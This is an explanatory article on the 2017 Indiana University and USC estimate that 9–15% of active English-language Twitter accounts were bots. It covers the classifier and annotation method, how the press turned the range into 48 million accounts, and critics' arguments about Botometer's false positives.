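# The 2017 Indiana University estimate that 9–15% of Twitter accounts were bots

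## What the estimate says and how it spread

In March 2017, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues estimated in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* that between 9% and 15% of active, English-language accounts on Twitter (now X) behaved like social bots, which are accounts controlled by software. Outsiders had no direct way to tell how many accounts were bots, and this became the best-known attempt to work it out. Newspapers, a US senator and a committee of the California Senate all cited the estimate. People cited it again in 2022, when Elon Musk, who had agreed to buy Twitter, disputed the company's own figures.

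The paper words its claim both broadly and narrowly. The abstract gives the broad version, "between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts are bots". Later, the percentage refers to accounts "exhibiting social bot behaviors", and the conclusion limits it to the active English-speaking population. The method supports only the narrow wording. The team examined about 14 million accounts with English-language profiles that posted roughly once a day or more, and a program classified each account from its public behaviour, without information about who operated it. "Active" here therefore means posting often. It excludes someone who read Twitter every day but never posted, although Twitter counted that person as an active user.

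Onur Varol, Clayton Davis, Filippo Menczer and Alessandro Flammini worked at Indiana University's Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research, and Emilio Ferrara at the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California (USC). They posted the paper as a preprint before publishing it in the proceedings of a conference on web and social media in May 2017. The program behind the estimate also powered BotOrNot, a free public tool that the group later renamed Botometer.

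The estimate has since become associated with Indiana's Observatory on Social Media, which is fair but slightly anachronistic. The Observatory began in May 2016 as a set of free web tools for tracing trends and memes, according to infoDOCKET's *Indiana University Data Scientists Launch Four Free Tools to Analyze Online Trends* (2016). Menczer directed the Center at the time. Davis, Ferrara and Flammini all co-wrote *OSoMe* (Davis, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2016), which presented the tools and the archive of 70 billion public tweets behind them. The university only later turned the Observatory into a $6 million research center, led by faculty of the older Center, according to CNetS's *New $6 million center will investigate media and technology in society*, so the 2017 paper carries the Center's name. When Menczer wrote in 2022 that his group at the Observatory had made the first estimate,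 he meant largely the same people, by then working under the Observatory's name.

### Bots, fake accounts and spam accounts

Much of the later dispute concerns three terms that people use interchangeably. Menczer and his doctoral student Kai-Cheng Yang distinguished them in a 2022 article for The Conversation, which the media-law blog Inforrm republished.

"Bot" describes how an account runs, meaning that software at least partly controls it. An account that automatically posts disaster alerts is a useful bot. "Fake" describes identity. A man who opens an account under his neighbour's name and photograph and types every post himself has a fake account, but not a bot. "Spam" describes content, specifically unsolicited bulk promotion. A shopkeeper who pastes the same advertisement under hundreds of strangers' posts is a spammer even if she does it by hand and under her own name. One account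 can be all three, as in Yang and Menczer's example of a program that poses as a human to post spam.

A count of bots and a count of fake accounts on the same platform can differ a good deal even if both are accurate. An account that posts automated disaster alerts is included only in the first, and one that a person runs by hand under a neighbour's photograph is included only in the second. Twitter's own published figure was for "false or spam accounts", which excludes automation the company permits. Researchers use the term "cyborgs" for accounts where a person supervises a program or takes turns with it. Varol and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to label these accounts, or how common they were.

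### How a program counts bots

A profile page seldom shows whether software runs the account, and nobody can inspect millions of profiles by hand, so the 2017 team used a classifier, a program that learns from examples people have labelled and sorts new cases by their resemblance to those examples. The classifier used 1,150 measurements of each account, such as its age, the length of its user name, the time between its tweets and the emotional tone of their words.

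Each account gets a bot score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for accounts that more closely resemble the bots in the training examples. To estimate how many accounts are bots, someone has to pick a threshold and count every account above it as a bot. A lower threshold misses fewer bots (false negatives) but wrongly counts more human accounts as bots (false positives).

Wrongly counted humans and missed bots do not simply cancel out. If 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and the program's threshold leads it to count 5% of humans as bots and miss 20% of bots, it will count 45 humans and 80 bots. That gives an estimate of 12.5% when the true share is 10%. The estimate is too high even though the error rate is four times as high for bots as for humans, because humans outnumber bots nine to one.

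Researchers often evaluate classifiers by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 2017 team's first model reached 0.95, a high score, on an older collection of known bots. But estimating prevalence requires a threshold for counting an account as a bot, which the AUC doesn't assess, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. The 9% and 15% figures came from models trained on different examples.

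### From 15% to 48 million

The paper gives percentages but no total number of bots on Twitter. The figure of 48 million seems to have come from CNBC, which is credited with it by both the Daily Excelsior, an Indian newspaper, on 11 March 2017 and the trade site Marketing Dive. Axios' *Almost 48 million Twitter accounts are bots* shows the calculation. Twitter had 319 million monthly active users, and 15% of that is 47.85 million. CBS News repeated the calculation but called 15% a high-end figure. The low end, 9%, would have given about 29 million.

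Reporters had some reason to prefer the top of the range. Varol and colleagues had warned that very sophisticated bots might have fooled the people who labelled the examples, in which case even 15% would be conservative. Ferrara was less guarded in a talk to colleagues that March, where he called 10% conservative and 15% more realistic, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *What's Going On* (2017).

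The team may also have endorsed the conversion. *Millions of social bots invaded Twitter!* is a short announcement of the paper that survives as a repost on a third party's website. It refers to "our work" and converts the 9–15% into "nearly 50 million accounts", out of more than 320 million users. The original is unconfirmed, but there is decent circumstantial evidence that Ferrara posted it. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Twitter Bot Analysis Receives Wide Media Coverage* (2017) directs readers to his blog for a research summary and a full list of press coverage, and the repost consists of those two things. The USC item, dated 16 March, reports coverage by more than 60 news outlets in three days. It also wrongly attributes the 48 million figure to the paper itself.

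The list of coverage in the repost shows roughly which details of the estimate reached the headlines. Of its 44 English-language headlines, 21 give the figure of 48 million and three give the range of 9–15%. None includes the detail that the accounts were English-language. Among the 25 headlines in other languages, the German site Netzpolitik kept both "active" and "English-language", and the Dutch broadcaster NOS gave a range of 30 to 50 million instead of a single number.

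The trouble with the 48 million is that it applies a share from one population to a much larger and different one. Twitter's monthly active users were people and programs all over the world, in every language, and they did not have to post anything to count. The sample held about 14 million frequent posters in English. Suppose that all 14 million were among the 319 million monthly users, and call the share of bots among the remaining 305 million *q*. On the upper estimate the total number of bots, in millions, is then

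0.15 × 14 + *q* × 305 = 2.1 + 305*q*.

The total matches the press figure only if *q*, the share of bots among accounts the paper did not cover, is also 15%. The total is about 5 million if *q* is 1% and about 63 million if it is 20%. The paper contains evidence for the 2.1 million bots among the accounts it covered, but none for *q*.

It is hard to tell whether the 48 million figure is too high or too low. Programs can post around the clock, so a sample of frequent posters may well contain a larger share of bots than the quieter accounts do, which would make the figure too high. But bots that exist only to pad follower counts have little need to post, so the sample would mostly have missed them.

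### "Fake or automated"

The description of the accounts changed along with the number. In the week the preprint appeared, Vice's *New Machine Learning Framework Uncovers Twitter's Vast Bot Population* already referred to "about 48 million fakes". Twitter immediately objected to the idea that bots are inherently bad. A spokesperson told CNBC that many were extremely beneficial, such as those that send natural-disaster alerts.

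Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, cited the figure on 1 November 2017 at a hearing on Russia's use of social media during the 2016 election. In his written statement, *Opening Statement of Vice Chairman Warner from Senate Intel Open Hearing*, Warner (2017) said he was concerned that Twitter was greatly underestimating the number of fake accounts and bots pushing disinformation. He cited independent researchers as estimating that up to 15% of accounts, potentially 48 million, were "fake or automated", with a footnote to the 2017 paper. His spoken wording was slightly different. In the transcript from PBS News Hour's *Facing tougher questions on Russian interference, social media giants vow to do better*, the 15% is of "active" accounts and the total is "45 million-plus".

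"Fake or automated" is a wider category than the one the researchers had estimated. It includes accounts that people run by hand under false identities, which the classifier was not trained to find. Warner also used the 15% figure to question whether Twitter was finding enough accounts linked to Russian operatives, after the company reported about 2,800. But Varol and colleagues had not tried to establish who ran the bots or how many of them spread falsehoods. When they grouped accounts by behaviour and inspected the groups with high bot scores, they found spammers, self-promoters such as recruiters and pornographic actresses, and accounts that relayed activity from services like YouTube and Instagram. They thought some accounts in the last group might belong to real people who had stopped using Twitter but left their apps connected.

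The number reached its next large audience in January 2018, when The New York Times published an investigation of Devumi, a company that sold Twitter followers. In *The Follower Factory*, Confessore (2018) wrote that by some calculations as many as 48 million of Twitter's reported active users were automated accounts "designed to simulate real people". The figure linked to CNBC's story from the previous March, not to the paper. The description of the accounts as simulating people was new, since the 2017 definition of a social bot requires only that software control the account, and the researchers mention bots that distribute news and coordinate volunteers.

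Axios' *Nearly 50 million fake Twitter accounts are being sold to real users* (2018) then combined the general figure with the story about Devumi. The investigation had estimated that the company had a stock of at least 3.5 million automated accounts, according to the syndicated text in The Irish Times' *The numbers game*. That is about a fourteenth of the number in the Axios headline.

By April the figure was being used to support a California bill, SB 1001, which would have made it unlawful to use a bot to mislead people in the state without disclosing that it was a bot. The staff analysis for the hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), cites the paper directly and reports its finding as "as many as 15 percent of Twitter accounts are fake". It adds that this would mean roughly 48 million bots, "automated to simulate real people", which is nearly the Times's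 phrase.

The bill defined a bot as software designed to mimic a person so well that a reasonable person could not tell the difference. An account that openly relays headlines would not meet that definition, but it could easily fall within the 15%. Legislators weighing a rule against concealed bots needed to know how many bots were concealed, which the paper does not estimate.

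## The researchers' case: how 9–15% was calculated

Varol and colleagues collected about 14 million accounts and trained a classifier on bots that other researchers had caught years earlier. They tested it on 3,000 hand-labelled accounts, retrained it with those labels, and counted the accounts that scored above a threshold. The estimate is a range of 9% to 15% because retraining changed the share of accounts above the threshold.

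### The sample

For three months from October 2015, the team monitored a stream containing about 10% of all public tweets. They kept the accounts that had an English-language profile, at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 tweets in those three months. They chose English because its speakers were the largest group on Twitter.

A tenth of all tweets is enough to find nearly every account that posts this often. An account with 90 tweets in the window would show up nine times on average. If Twitter had picked the tweets at random, the chance of missing it entirely would be 0.9<sup>90</sup>, which is less than one in 10,000. Varol (2022) points out in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* that the selection wasn't quite random, because Twitter filtered tweets by their ID numbers. Still, the stream avoids a worse problem with the common method of starting from a few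 accounts and following their connections outward, which favours whatever part of the network the search started in.

### What the program measured

For each account the team downloaded up to 200 of its latest tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned it. Twitter limited how fast outsiders could request data, so these caps saved a lot of time, but the researchers acknowledged that they also made the measurements noisier. The 1,150 measurements, or features, fall into six classes:

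- User features come from the profile, such as the number of digits in the account's name.
- Friend features describe the accounts that it retweets or mentions, and those that retweet or mention it. One example is the share of them that still have the default profile picture.
- Network features describe the pattern of links between accounts that retweet or mention one another, such as how dense those links are.
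- Timing features include the gap between one tweet and the next.
- Content features include the number of words in a tweet and the proportion that are verbs.
- Sentiment features include a happiness score for the words and a count of emoticons.

The program uses so many features partly because it summarises many quantities in eight ways. For the gap between tweets, it records the shortest, longest, median and average gap, plus four statistics on how the gaps are distributed. Many features therefore overlap, and the ten most useful were enough to reach an AUC of 0.9. Using only profile features, or only content features, gave a slightly higher AUC.

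### Training on old bots

The classifier is a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is like a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about an account's features, such as whether the account is less than 60 days old, and each path through it ends in a label of "bot" or "human". A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its training examples too closely. The team trained 100 trees, each on a different random selection of examples and features, so the quirks differ from tree to tree and largely average out. The forest ranked bots and humans better than the three other standard methods the team tried, one of which was a single decision tree.

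An account's bot score is the fraction of trees that classify it as a bot, so if 60 of the 100 trees do, it scores 0.6. The score isn't a probability, though users of the group's public tool often read 0.6 as a 60% chance that the account was a bot, according to Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Developments in the arms race between social bots and AI countermeasures*. A forest trained on other bots would give the same account a different score.

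The first training examples came from *Seven Months with the Devils* (Lee, Eoff and Caverlee, 2011), which used 60 decoy Twitter accounts, or honeypots, to catch about 36,000 suspected "content polluters". The decoys posted meaningless messages, on the theory that no human would want to follow them. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) gives the dates of the experiment as 30 December 2009 to 2 August 2010, so the bots were over five years old when the 2017 team began sampling. The team used about 15,000 of these bots, along with 16,000 verified human accounts.

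Lee and his co-authors were looking for spammers and distributors of malware, which isn't quite the same as looking for automated accounts. A person who followed thousands of strangers by hand to promote a product could also have followed a decoy. Yang and colleagues say later analysis confirmed the decoys' followers were bots.

The first model's AUC of 0.95 came from this collection. The team split the accounts into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test. The model therefore couldn't score well simply by memorising the answers, but every test account still came from the same old collection. The 0.95 measures how well the model recognised bots from 2010, and the team needed to know how well it would recognise bots from 2015.

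### Labelling 3,000 accounts by hand

The team used this first classifier to score all 14 million accounts, then randomly picked 300 from each tenth of the score range (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). Most accounts had low scores, so a simple random sample would have contained few bots to learn from. But the share of bots among these 3,000 accounts can't be used directly as an estimate of the share of bots on Twitter.

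With help from four volunteers, the researchers looked at each public profile and marked it as human, bot or undecided. Some accounts had obvious flags, such as a stock photograph or a habit of retweeting, within seconds, everything another account posted. But the team found no simple set of rules for every case, so they showed the annotators examples of bots and humans instead of giving precise instructions. The annotators spent an average of 33 seconds on accounts they labelled human and 37 seconds on those they labelled bots. Varol told Nicodemo (2017), in *Spotting a social bot might be harder than you think*, that he himself looked for accounts that followed many people who didn't follow them back, and for repetitive tweets on a single subject, such as a weight-loss supplement.

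At least a tenth of the accounts went to more than one annotator, so that the team could check whether people agreed. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 75% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always agree. The annotators' kappa was 0.41, about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Given that they agreed 75% of the time, this implies that they would have agreed roughly 58% of the time by chance.

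Varol and colleagues call the agreement between annotators moderate, but they also conclude that the results suggest "high confidence in the annotation process". That seems generous, since two people looking at the same profile disagreed a quarter of the time. The annotators agreed slightly more often with the classifier (79%, with a kappa of 0.5) than with one another. The overlap between annotators may have been as small as a tenth, so many of the labels may reflect one person's opinion.

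The researchers then discarded the undecided accounts. Yang and colleagues list a version of this annotated dataset with 826 bots and 1,747 humans. All accuracy figures based on the dataset measure how closely the program agreed with these labels.

### How well the program did on newer accounts

The team tested the original classifier on the annotated accounts and then trained new ones, with these results:

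| Training accounts | Test accounts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Honeypot | 0.95 |
| Honeypot | Annotated | 0.85 |
| Annotated | Annotated | 0.89 |
| Both | Both | 0.94 |

The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 means that the chance of ranking a random bot below a random human tripled, from 5% to 15%. The newer bots were harder to tell from people. When the team scored both collections with a model trained on a mixture of the two, the honeypot bots clustered around 0.9, the newer bots around 0.6 and the humans in both collections around 0.1. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, found the same weakness when they trained separate forests on single collections of accounts. Many of the forests did much worse when tested on other collections.

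Retraining on both datasets brought the AUC back up to 0.94, but the test accounts now also included the old bots, which were easy to recognise. The 0.89 is therefore a better guide to how well the program performed on the newer accounts alone.

The researchers also measured accuracy, the share of accounts that a program gets right, which is different from AUC. They checked the original classifier at different score levels. It was right more than 90% of the time for scores below 0.4, between 60% and 80% of the time from 0.4 to 0.8, and more than 70% of the time above 0.8. They weighted these results by how common each score was among the 14 million accounts, which gave an overall accuracy of 86%. The two measures are easy to confuse. Ferrara, a co-author of the 2017 paper, later summarised its AUCs of 0.90 to 0.94 as "90-94% accuracy". The same summary gave the annotators' agreement as 88%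 instead of 75%.

At the best threshold, the program counted 15% of the accounts labelled human as bots and missed 11% of those labelled bots. The first error affects the estimate more.

The team examined a sample of the disagreements and found that the program tended to misclassify people whose other apps posted tweets for them, unusually active users who retweeted a lot, and accounts that several people ran for an organisation. It also tended to give high scores to people who tweeted in more than one language, so the team gave the public tool an additional classifier that ignores language.

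### From scores to 9% and 15%

The researchers tried different thresholds and kept the one that classified the most labelled accounts correctly. They then applied it to the 14 million accounts and counted those that scored above it as bots. They presented the resulting share as their own assessment, alongside an estimate that Twitter had published in 2014.

They did this for several models, each with its own threshold. The model trained only on the honeypot dataset gave an estimate of 9%, or about 1.3 million accounts. Models trained only on the annotated dataset gave estimates as high as 15%, or about 2.1 million. Estimates from models trained on mixtures of the two fell in between.

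Varol and colleagues attribute the gap to the age of the honeypot bots. A program trained only on crude bots from 2010 will give low scores to bots that behave more like people, and so miss them. This is plausible, and the lower scores of the newer bots support it. But a program trained on the annotators' judgements could also find more bots because it has learned to label some people's ambiguous accounts as bots. Either explanation, or a mix of both, could account for the gap between the two models.

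The range of 9–15% is the spread between estimates from models trained on different examples. It is not a confidence interval, which would reflect random sampling error. With 14 million randomly chosen accounts, a 95% confidence interval around 15% would extend only about 0.02 percentage points either way. The researchers call the ends of the range lower and upper bounds, but they are bounds only on what these particular models produced. If all the models shared an error, for instance because the annotators consistently misjudged some type of account, the true share could lie outside the range.

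The group later used the upper end of the estimate in its own tool, Botometer. In 2018 it added a feature that converts a bot score into the probability that an account is automated. This calculation requires an assumption about how common bots are, because the same score implies a lower probability when bots are rare. Yang and colleagues report that Botometer uses 15%, and they cite the 2017 estimate for that figure. Anyone who used those probabilities to check the estimate would therefore be relying on the estimate itself.

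### Why the researchers thought 15% might be too low

The researchers called even 15% conservative mainly because sophisticated bots could fool the annotators. The annotators would label those bots human, and the program would then learn to treat similar accounts as human. Varol told Nicodemo that someone running many bots might step in now and then to join a conversation, because most bots couldn't hold one. An annotator who spent half a minute on a profile might miss that. Bots that work together can also look normal when someone examines them one at a time.

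This is a good reason to think the annotators missed some bots. It doesn't establish that 15% is too low overall, because they could also have mistaken people for bots. They agreed less about accounts with high bot scores than about accounts with low ones, so their "bot" labels were probably less reliable than their "human" labels.

Cyborgs raise a different difficulty. *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a person who sets up a program to post from a blog or news feed and comes back from time to time to tweet and talk to friends. The 2017 annotators had to label such an account human or bot, or mark it undecided, in which case the team discarded it. More careful inspection wouldn't help much, because two people could know exactly how the account works and still disagree about the label.

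Varol and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of prevalence are "highly dependent on the definition and sophistication of the bots". Two years later, Yang and colleagues said that there was still no agreed working definition of a social bot, and by 2022 Varol was arguing that researchers should treat being a bot as a matter of degree. If so, the share of accounts that are bots depends on where someone draws the line. The annotators of the dataset drew it by personal judgement, and Varol and colleagues then set the threshold at the score that best reproduced the annotators' choices.

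### How the accounts behaved

The team also used the model trained on both datasets to study how accounts with different scores interacted. They collected 46 billion follower links, 7 billion of them between accounts in the sample. Low-scoring accounts mostly followed one another, while high-scoring accounts mostly followed, and were followed by, other high-scoring accounts, although people also followed some simple bots, such as those that share news.

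People were more likely than bots to follow each other back. Most accounts with high bot scores had fewer than a fifth of their follows returned, possibly because simple bots follow users at random. A small group had nearly all their follows returned, and the researchers suspected that these were networks of bots following each other.

Simple bots tended to retweet other simple bots, but they often mentioned accounts with middling scores, which the researchers interpreted as sophisticated bots. These accounts retweeted people without mentioning them, perhaps because they couldn't keep up a conversation. People retweeted bots too, but rarely mentioned them.

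These patterns are suggestive, but they are based on scores, not confirmed bots. The program was least reliable for mid-range scores, so some of the "sophisticated bots" were probably people. The scores were also based partly on whom each account retweeted and mentioned, which may have produced part of the pattern.

Finally, the researchers sorted the accounts into ten groups by their similarity on the 100 most important features, and inspected a random selection from each. Six groups consisted mainly of people, and one contained a mix of people, cyborgs and sophisticated bots. The other three had high average bot scores: self-promoters, spammers (who posted constantly but had few followers) and accounts that relayed activity from other services.

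Software was posting the relay accounts' tweets, so it is reasonable to count the accounts as bots under the paper's definition, even if some belonged to people who had left their apps connected. But the annotators had labelled some accounts with app-generated posts as human, and the team listed those accounts among the program's errors. The paper doesn't report how much of the 9–15% such accounts make up.

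## The critics' case: people counted as bots

Critics' main objection to the 9–15% estimate is that it counted some people as bots. When nearly every account is human, a program that misclassifies only a small percentage of people can still mistake many of them for bots. Critics tested Botometer, the research group's public tool, on accounts they knew belonged to people, and it labeled between 0.4% and 47% of them as bots. But they didn't rerun the 2017 count, so working out what their tests mean for the estimate takes some arithmetic.

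### How false positives add up

A bot count includes the bots that a program finds and the people it mistakes for bots. If *p* is the true share of bots, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then

share counted as bots = *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR

On their labelled accounts, Varol and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 11%, but they didn't put these rates into the formula. At these rates, the program would count 15% of accounts as bots, the top of the published range, even if Twitter had no bots. If 15% of accounts really were bots, it would count 26%.

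The error rates for the labelled accounts don't carry over to Twitter as a whole, so they don't show that the whole estimate consists of mistakes. The team picked equal numbers of accounts from each tenth of the score range, so people with high or borderline scores were far more common in the labelled sample than in the population. Suppose a program wrongly counts as bots 1% of people with clearly human scores and 40% of people with borderline scores. Its false positive rate is about 5% in a population where one person in ten is borderline, but about 20% in a sample where half are.

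The same sampling probably made the FNR look too low. Bots with low scores are the ones the program misses, and the labelled sample contained relatively few of them. Both rates therefore need adjusting, and the adjustments push the estimate in opposite directions. Rearranging the formula gives

*p* = (share counted as bots − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

The table applies this to the 15% figure. These corrections don't come from the 2017 paper, and all the rates except the 11% are illustrative.

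| False positive rate | True share if the program misses 11% of bots | True share if it misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 10% |
| 5% | 12% | 18% |
| 2% | 15% | 22% |

If the program missed 11% of bots, the 15% estimate is right only if the program also mistook about 2% of people for bots, so that the two errors cancel out.

The paper contains one error figure weighted to the population. The classifier trained on the honeypot dataset was right about 86% of accounts, so it was wrong about 14%, which is more than the 9% it counted as bots. If both figures came from the same threshold, the true share of bots would be 23% if all the mistakes were missed bots, and 5% if every account counted as a bot was a person and the other mistakes were missed bots.

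The team had the data to narrow this down. They knew how common each range of scores was among the 14 million accounts, and they had labelled accounts from every range. Weighting the labels accordingly would have given a direct estimate of how many accounts the annotators would call bots, without a threshold. They used this weighting to calculate accuracy but didn't publish the equivalent figure for prevalence.

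### Politicians and self-declared bots

A bot-detection tool's precision is the share of the accounts it flags that are bots. Its recall is the share of all bots that it flags, or 1 − FNR. Precision depends on how common bots are, so a tool can have high precision in a test where half the accounts are bots and low precision on a platform where bots are rare.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, measured both for Botometer. They deliberately chose mostly easy cases. The people included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and the bots came largely from Botwiki, a site that catalogues creative Twitter bots. They added the surviving accounts from the 2017 annotated dataset, which brought the total to 4,134 accounts, and collected scores daily for three months in 2019.

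They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots. At a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German party followers had used, 41% of the accounts the tool flagged were human (precision 0.59), and it missed 80% of the bots (recall 0.2). For German politicians combined with the mostly English-language Botwiki bots, precision was 0.24 and recall 0.1. The tool did much better with US politicians, with an AUC of 0.93 compared with 0.77 for German politicians, so the German result is a poor guide to an estimate that covered only English-language accounts.

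A precision of 0.59 means that 41% of the accounts the tool labels as bots are people, but it doesn't imply that the tool overestimates the number of bots. With these error rates, if 15% of accounts were bots, the tool would label about 5% as bots, a third of the correct total. The implied false positive rate is only about 2.5%, so people can make up a large share of the accounts labeled as bots even when the tool mislabels few of them.

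Rauchfleisch and Kaiser assumed that 15% of accounts were bots, a figure they took from the 2017 paper, so their results aren't an independent check on it. If the true share were 5%, the same error rates would mean that only about 30% of the accounts labeled as bots were bots. They also tested version 3 of Botometer, which had more training data than the 2017 models, and used a threshold from a different study. Their figures therefore don't measure the error in the 9–15% estimate.

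The scores were also unstable. Over the three months, 27% of the Botwiki group scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another, as did 7% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the US ones. Two researchers using the tool a week apart could therefore label different accounts as bots. Their totals might differ less, because accounts cross the threshold in both directions.

Botometer's makers replied to an early version of this study in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that the tool made mistakes but thought the critics might have exaggerated the false positives by assuming that no politician used automation. They pointed out that media teams often run politicians' accounts and use software to schedule posts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser responded by inspecting all 27 politicians who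 had scored above 0.76. Only one showed automation that might explain the score, as her Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. Most of the others were largely inactive.

The critics have the stronger argument in this exchange, but their answer also makes the test less relevant to the 2017 estimate. The 2017 sample left out anyone who had tweeted fewer than 90 times in three months, so it would have excluded politicians who had stopped tweeting regularly.

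Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues also introduced version 4 of Botometer, which uses a separate random forest for each type of bot. Across six test collections, average recall rose from 42% to 84% and precision from 52% to 64%. On a combined collection of 9,432 bots and 8,862 people, the new version had a recall of 86% and a precision of 70%, which implies that it still counted about 39% of the people as bots. With those error rates, precision would fall to about 28% on a platform where 15% of accounts were bots. The collections were hard, the program mostly hadn't trained on them, and Botometer's makers warn that it is easy to pick examples that make any method look bad.

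The 2017 model that produced the 9% estimate was trained only on the honeypot dataset, which Botometer's makers later dropped from the training data for version 4. Version 4 gave high bot scores to 332 accounts that were labeled as human and had received low scores from version 3. Three-quarters of these accounts came from the honeypot dataset. The makers inspected a random 50 of the 332 and found that most had gone inactive, turned to spam or come under the control of other apps.

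### Checking the flagged accounts by hand

*The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, a 2019 opinion piece by computer science professor Florian Gallwitz and data journalist Michael Kreil, made a much broader attack, doubting that social bots existed at all. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer, at a threshold of 0.5 (2.5 on its five-point display), flagged as bots 60 of 515 members of the German parliament, seven of 68 Nobel laureates and a third of 396 staff accounts at the German news agency dpa.

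These are real mistakes, but public figures and journalists don't use Twitter like everyone else, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary users. The percentages also changed a lot between versions of the tool. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, report that it flagged 47% of members of Congress in April 2018 and 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect that its makers had since added these accounts to the training data. The tool also missed many bots, including 61% of those on Botwiki.

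The 2022 paper also argues that counting bots with a classifier is circular. A borderline score is decent evidence of a bot if half of all accounts are bots, but if only one in a hundred is, the account probably belongs to an unusual person. The best threshold therefore depends on how common bots are, which is what the researcher is trying to measure. A researcher who expects many bots can choose a low threshold, which then labels more accounts as bots.

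The critics' objection applies to the 2017 estimate to some extent. Varol and colleagues chose the threshold that classified the most labelled accounts correctly, and bots made up between a third and a half of their labelled collections. If bots were rarer than that on Twitter, the threshold was probably too low and counted too many people as bots.

The correction formula works even when the scores of bots and people overlap a lot, provided that someone measures the error rates on a representative sample. It doesn't require knowing the share of bots in advance. Gallwitz and Kreil therefore go too far when they conclude that a count is reliable only if the scores barely overlap.

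The tool's makers also object to arbitrary thresholds. In their 2023 chapter, Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the whole distribution of scores between groups, or repeating an analysis at several thresholds. These methods can show whether one group looks more automated than another, but not what percentage of accounts are bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against relying on distributions, because groups with the same share of bots had quite different distributions.

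Gallwitz and Kreil's best evidence comes from inspecting flagged accounts. They scored about 522,000 followers of German political parties, and 52% came out above 0.76. They then looked at every 2,500th of these high-scoring accounts, 109 in total, and concluded that none was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which was enough to give a new account a very high score. Long inactivity seemed to have a similar effect. Neither problem would have affected the 2017 sample much, since it included only regular posters.

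Their other check is more relevant because it involved accounts that had tweeted about vaccines. A different team had scored 5.1 million of these accounts and counted the 198,000 that scored above 0.5 as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132 of those, of which 11 no longer existed. They judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be human, with no sign of automation. Even if the other five and all 11 missing accounts were bots, only 12% of the sample would have been correctly labeled.

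That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to study the flagged accounts, but the wrongly flagged people made up less than 4% of the 5.1 million. Gallwitz and Kreil cite two other studies in which researchers checked the tool by hand. In one, it flagged 29 of 500 randomly chosen accounts, all of them human. In the other, it flagged 68 of 675, and all but one were human. The three checks suggest false positive rates of roughly 4% to 10%. If the 2017 model had similar rates and missed 11% of bots, correcting its 15% estimate would give a figure between 6% and 13%. This is a very rough guide because the versions, thresholds and topics all differed. If the model missed more bots, the true share would be higher.

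Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), including Menczer, dispute these checks in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of changing their criteria within a single study and of labelling accounts as human when apps posted some of their tweets. Botometer's makers count partly automated accounts as bots, so labelling them as human would inflate the false positive rate.

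The complaint about definitions is fair, because Gallwitz and Kreil reserve "social bot" for an automated account that poses as a person to manipulate opinion, which is much narrower than the 2017 definition. But most of the accounts they inspected showed no automation, so flagging them was a mistake under either definition. Among the 109 party followers, they mention eight with posts from games or other platforms, and counting all eight as bots would still leave 101 mistakes.

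### What the classifiers learned

In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to the labelled accounts that researchers use to train bot detectors. They trained decision trees at most four questions deep on 11 public datasets. On most of the datasets, the trees did nearly as well as far more complex programs.

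In one dataset, a decision tree could separate bots from people with 98% accuracy based on whether an account had used the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters. The rule reflected how the researchers had found those accounts, so it does not help identify bots elsewhere.

The honeypot dataset has a similar problem. Two levels of questions classified its accounts with 91% accuracy. One important question was when the account had opened, because few of the bots were more than a month old when the decoys started running. The 2017 classifier also used account age, so its AUC of 0.95 on this dataset may partly reflect when Lee and colleagues ran their decoys. When Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on the other datasets and tested it on this one, its accuracy on bots and its accuracy on people averaged 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.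 They gave it only a few basic account statistics, so a program with more information might have done better.

This criticism weakens the 9% estimate more than the 15% estimate. Hays and colleagues didn't analyse the 2017 annotated dataset on its own, and the accounts in that dataset came from a general stream of tweets instead of a trap. The dataset's main weakness is that it relies on the annotators' judgement.

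Cresci and colleagues reply that it is unfair to compare a general-purpose detector with a simple rule fitted to one dataset. This somewhat misses the point, since Hays and colleagues say that their rules wouldn't make useful detectors. A better reply is that bots often come in groups under one operator, so any collection of them will have peculiarities. Cresci and colleagues agree that bot detection is far from solved, and argue that nobody can draw a random sample of all bots, because the operators of many are trying to stay hidden. If that is right, the false negative rate will always be partly guesswork. The false positive rate is easier to measure, because researchers can take a random sample of accounts and inspect the ones a program flags.

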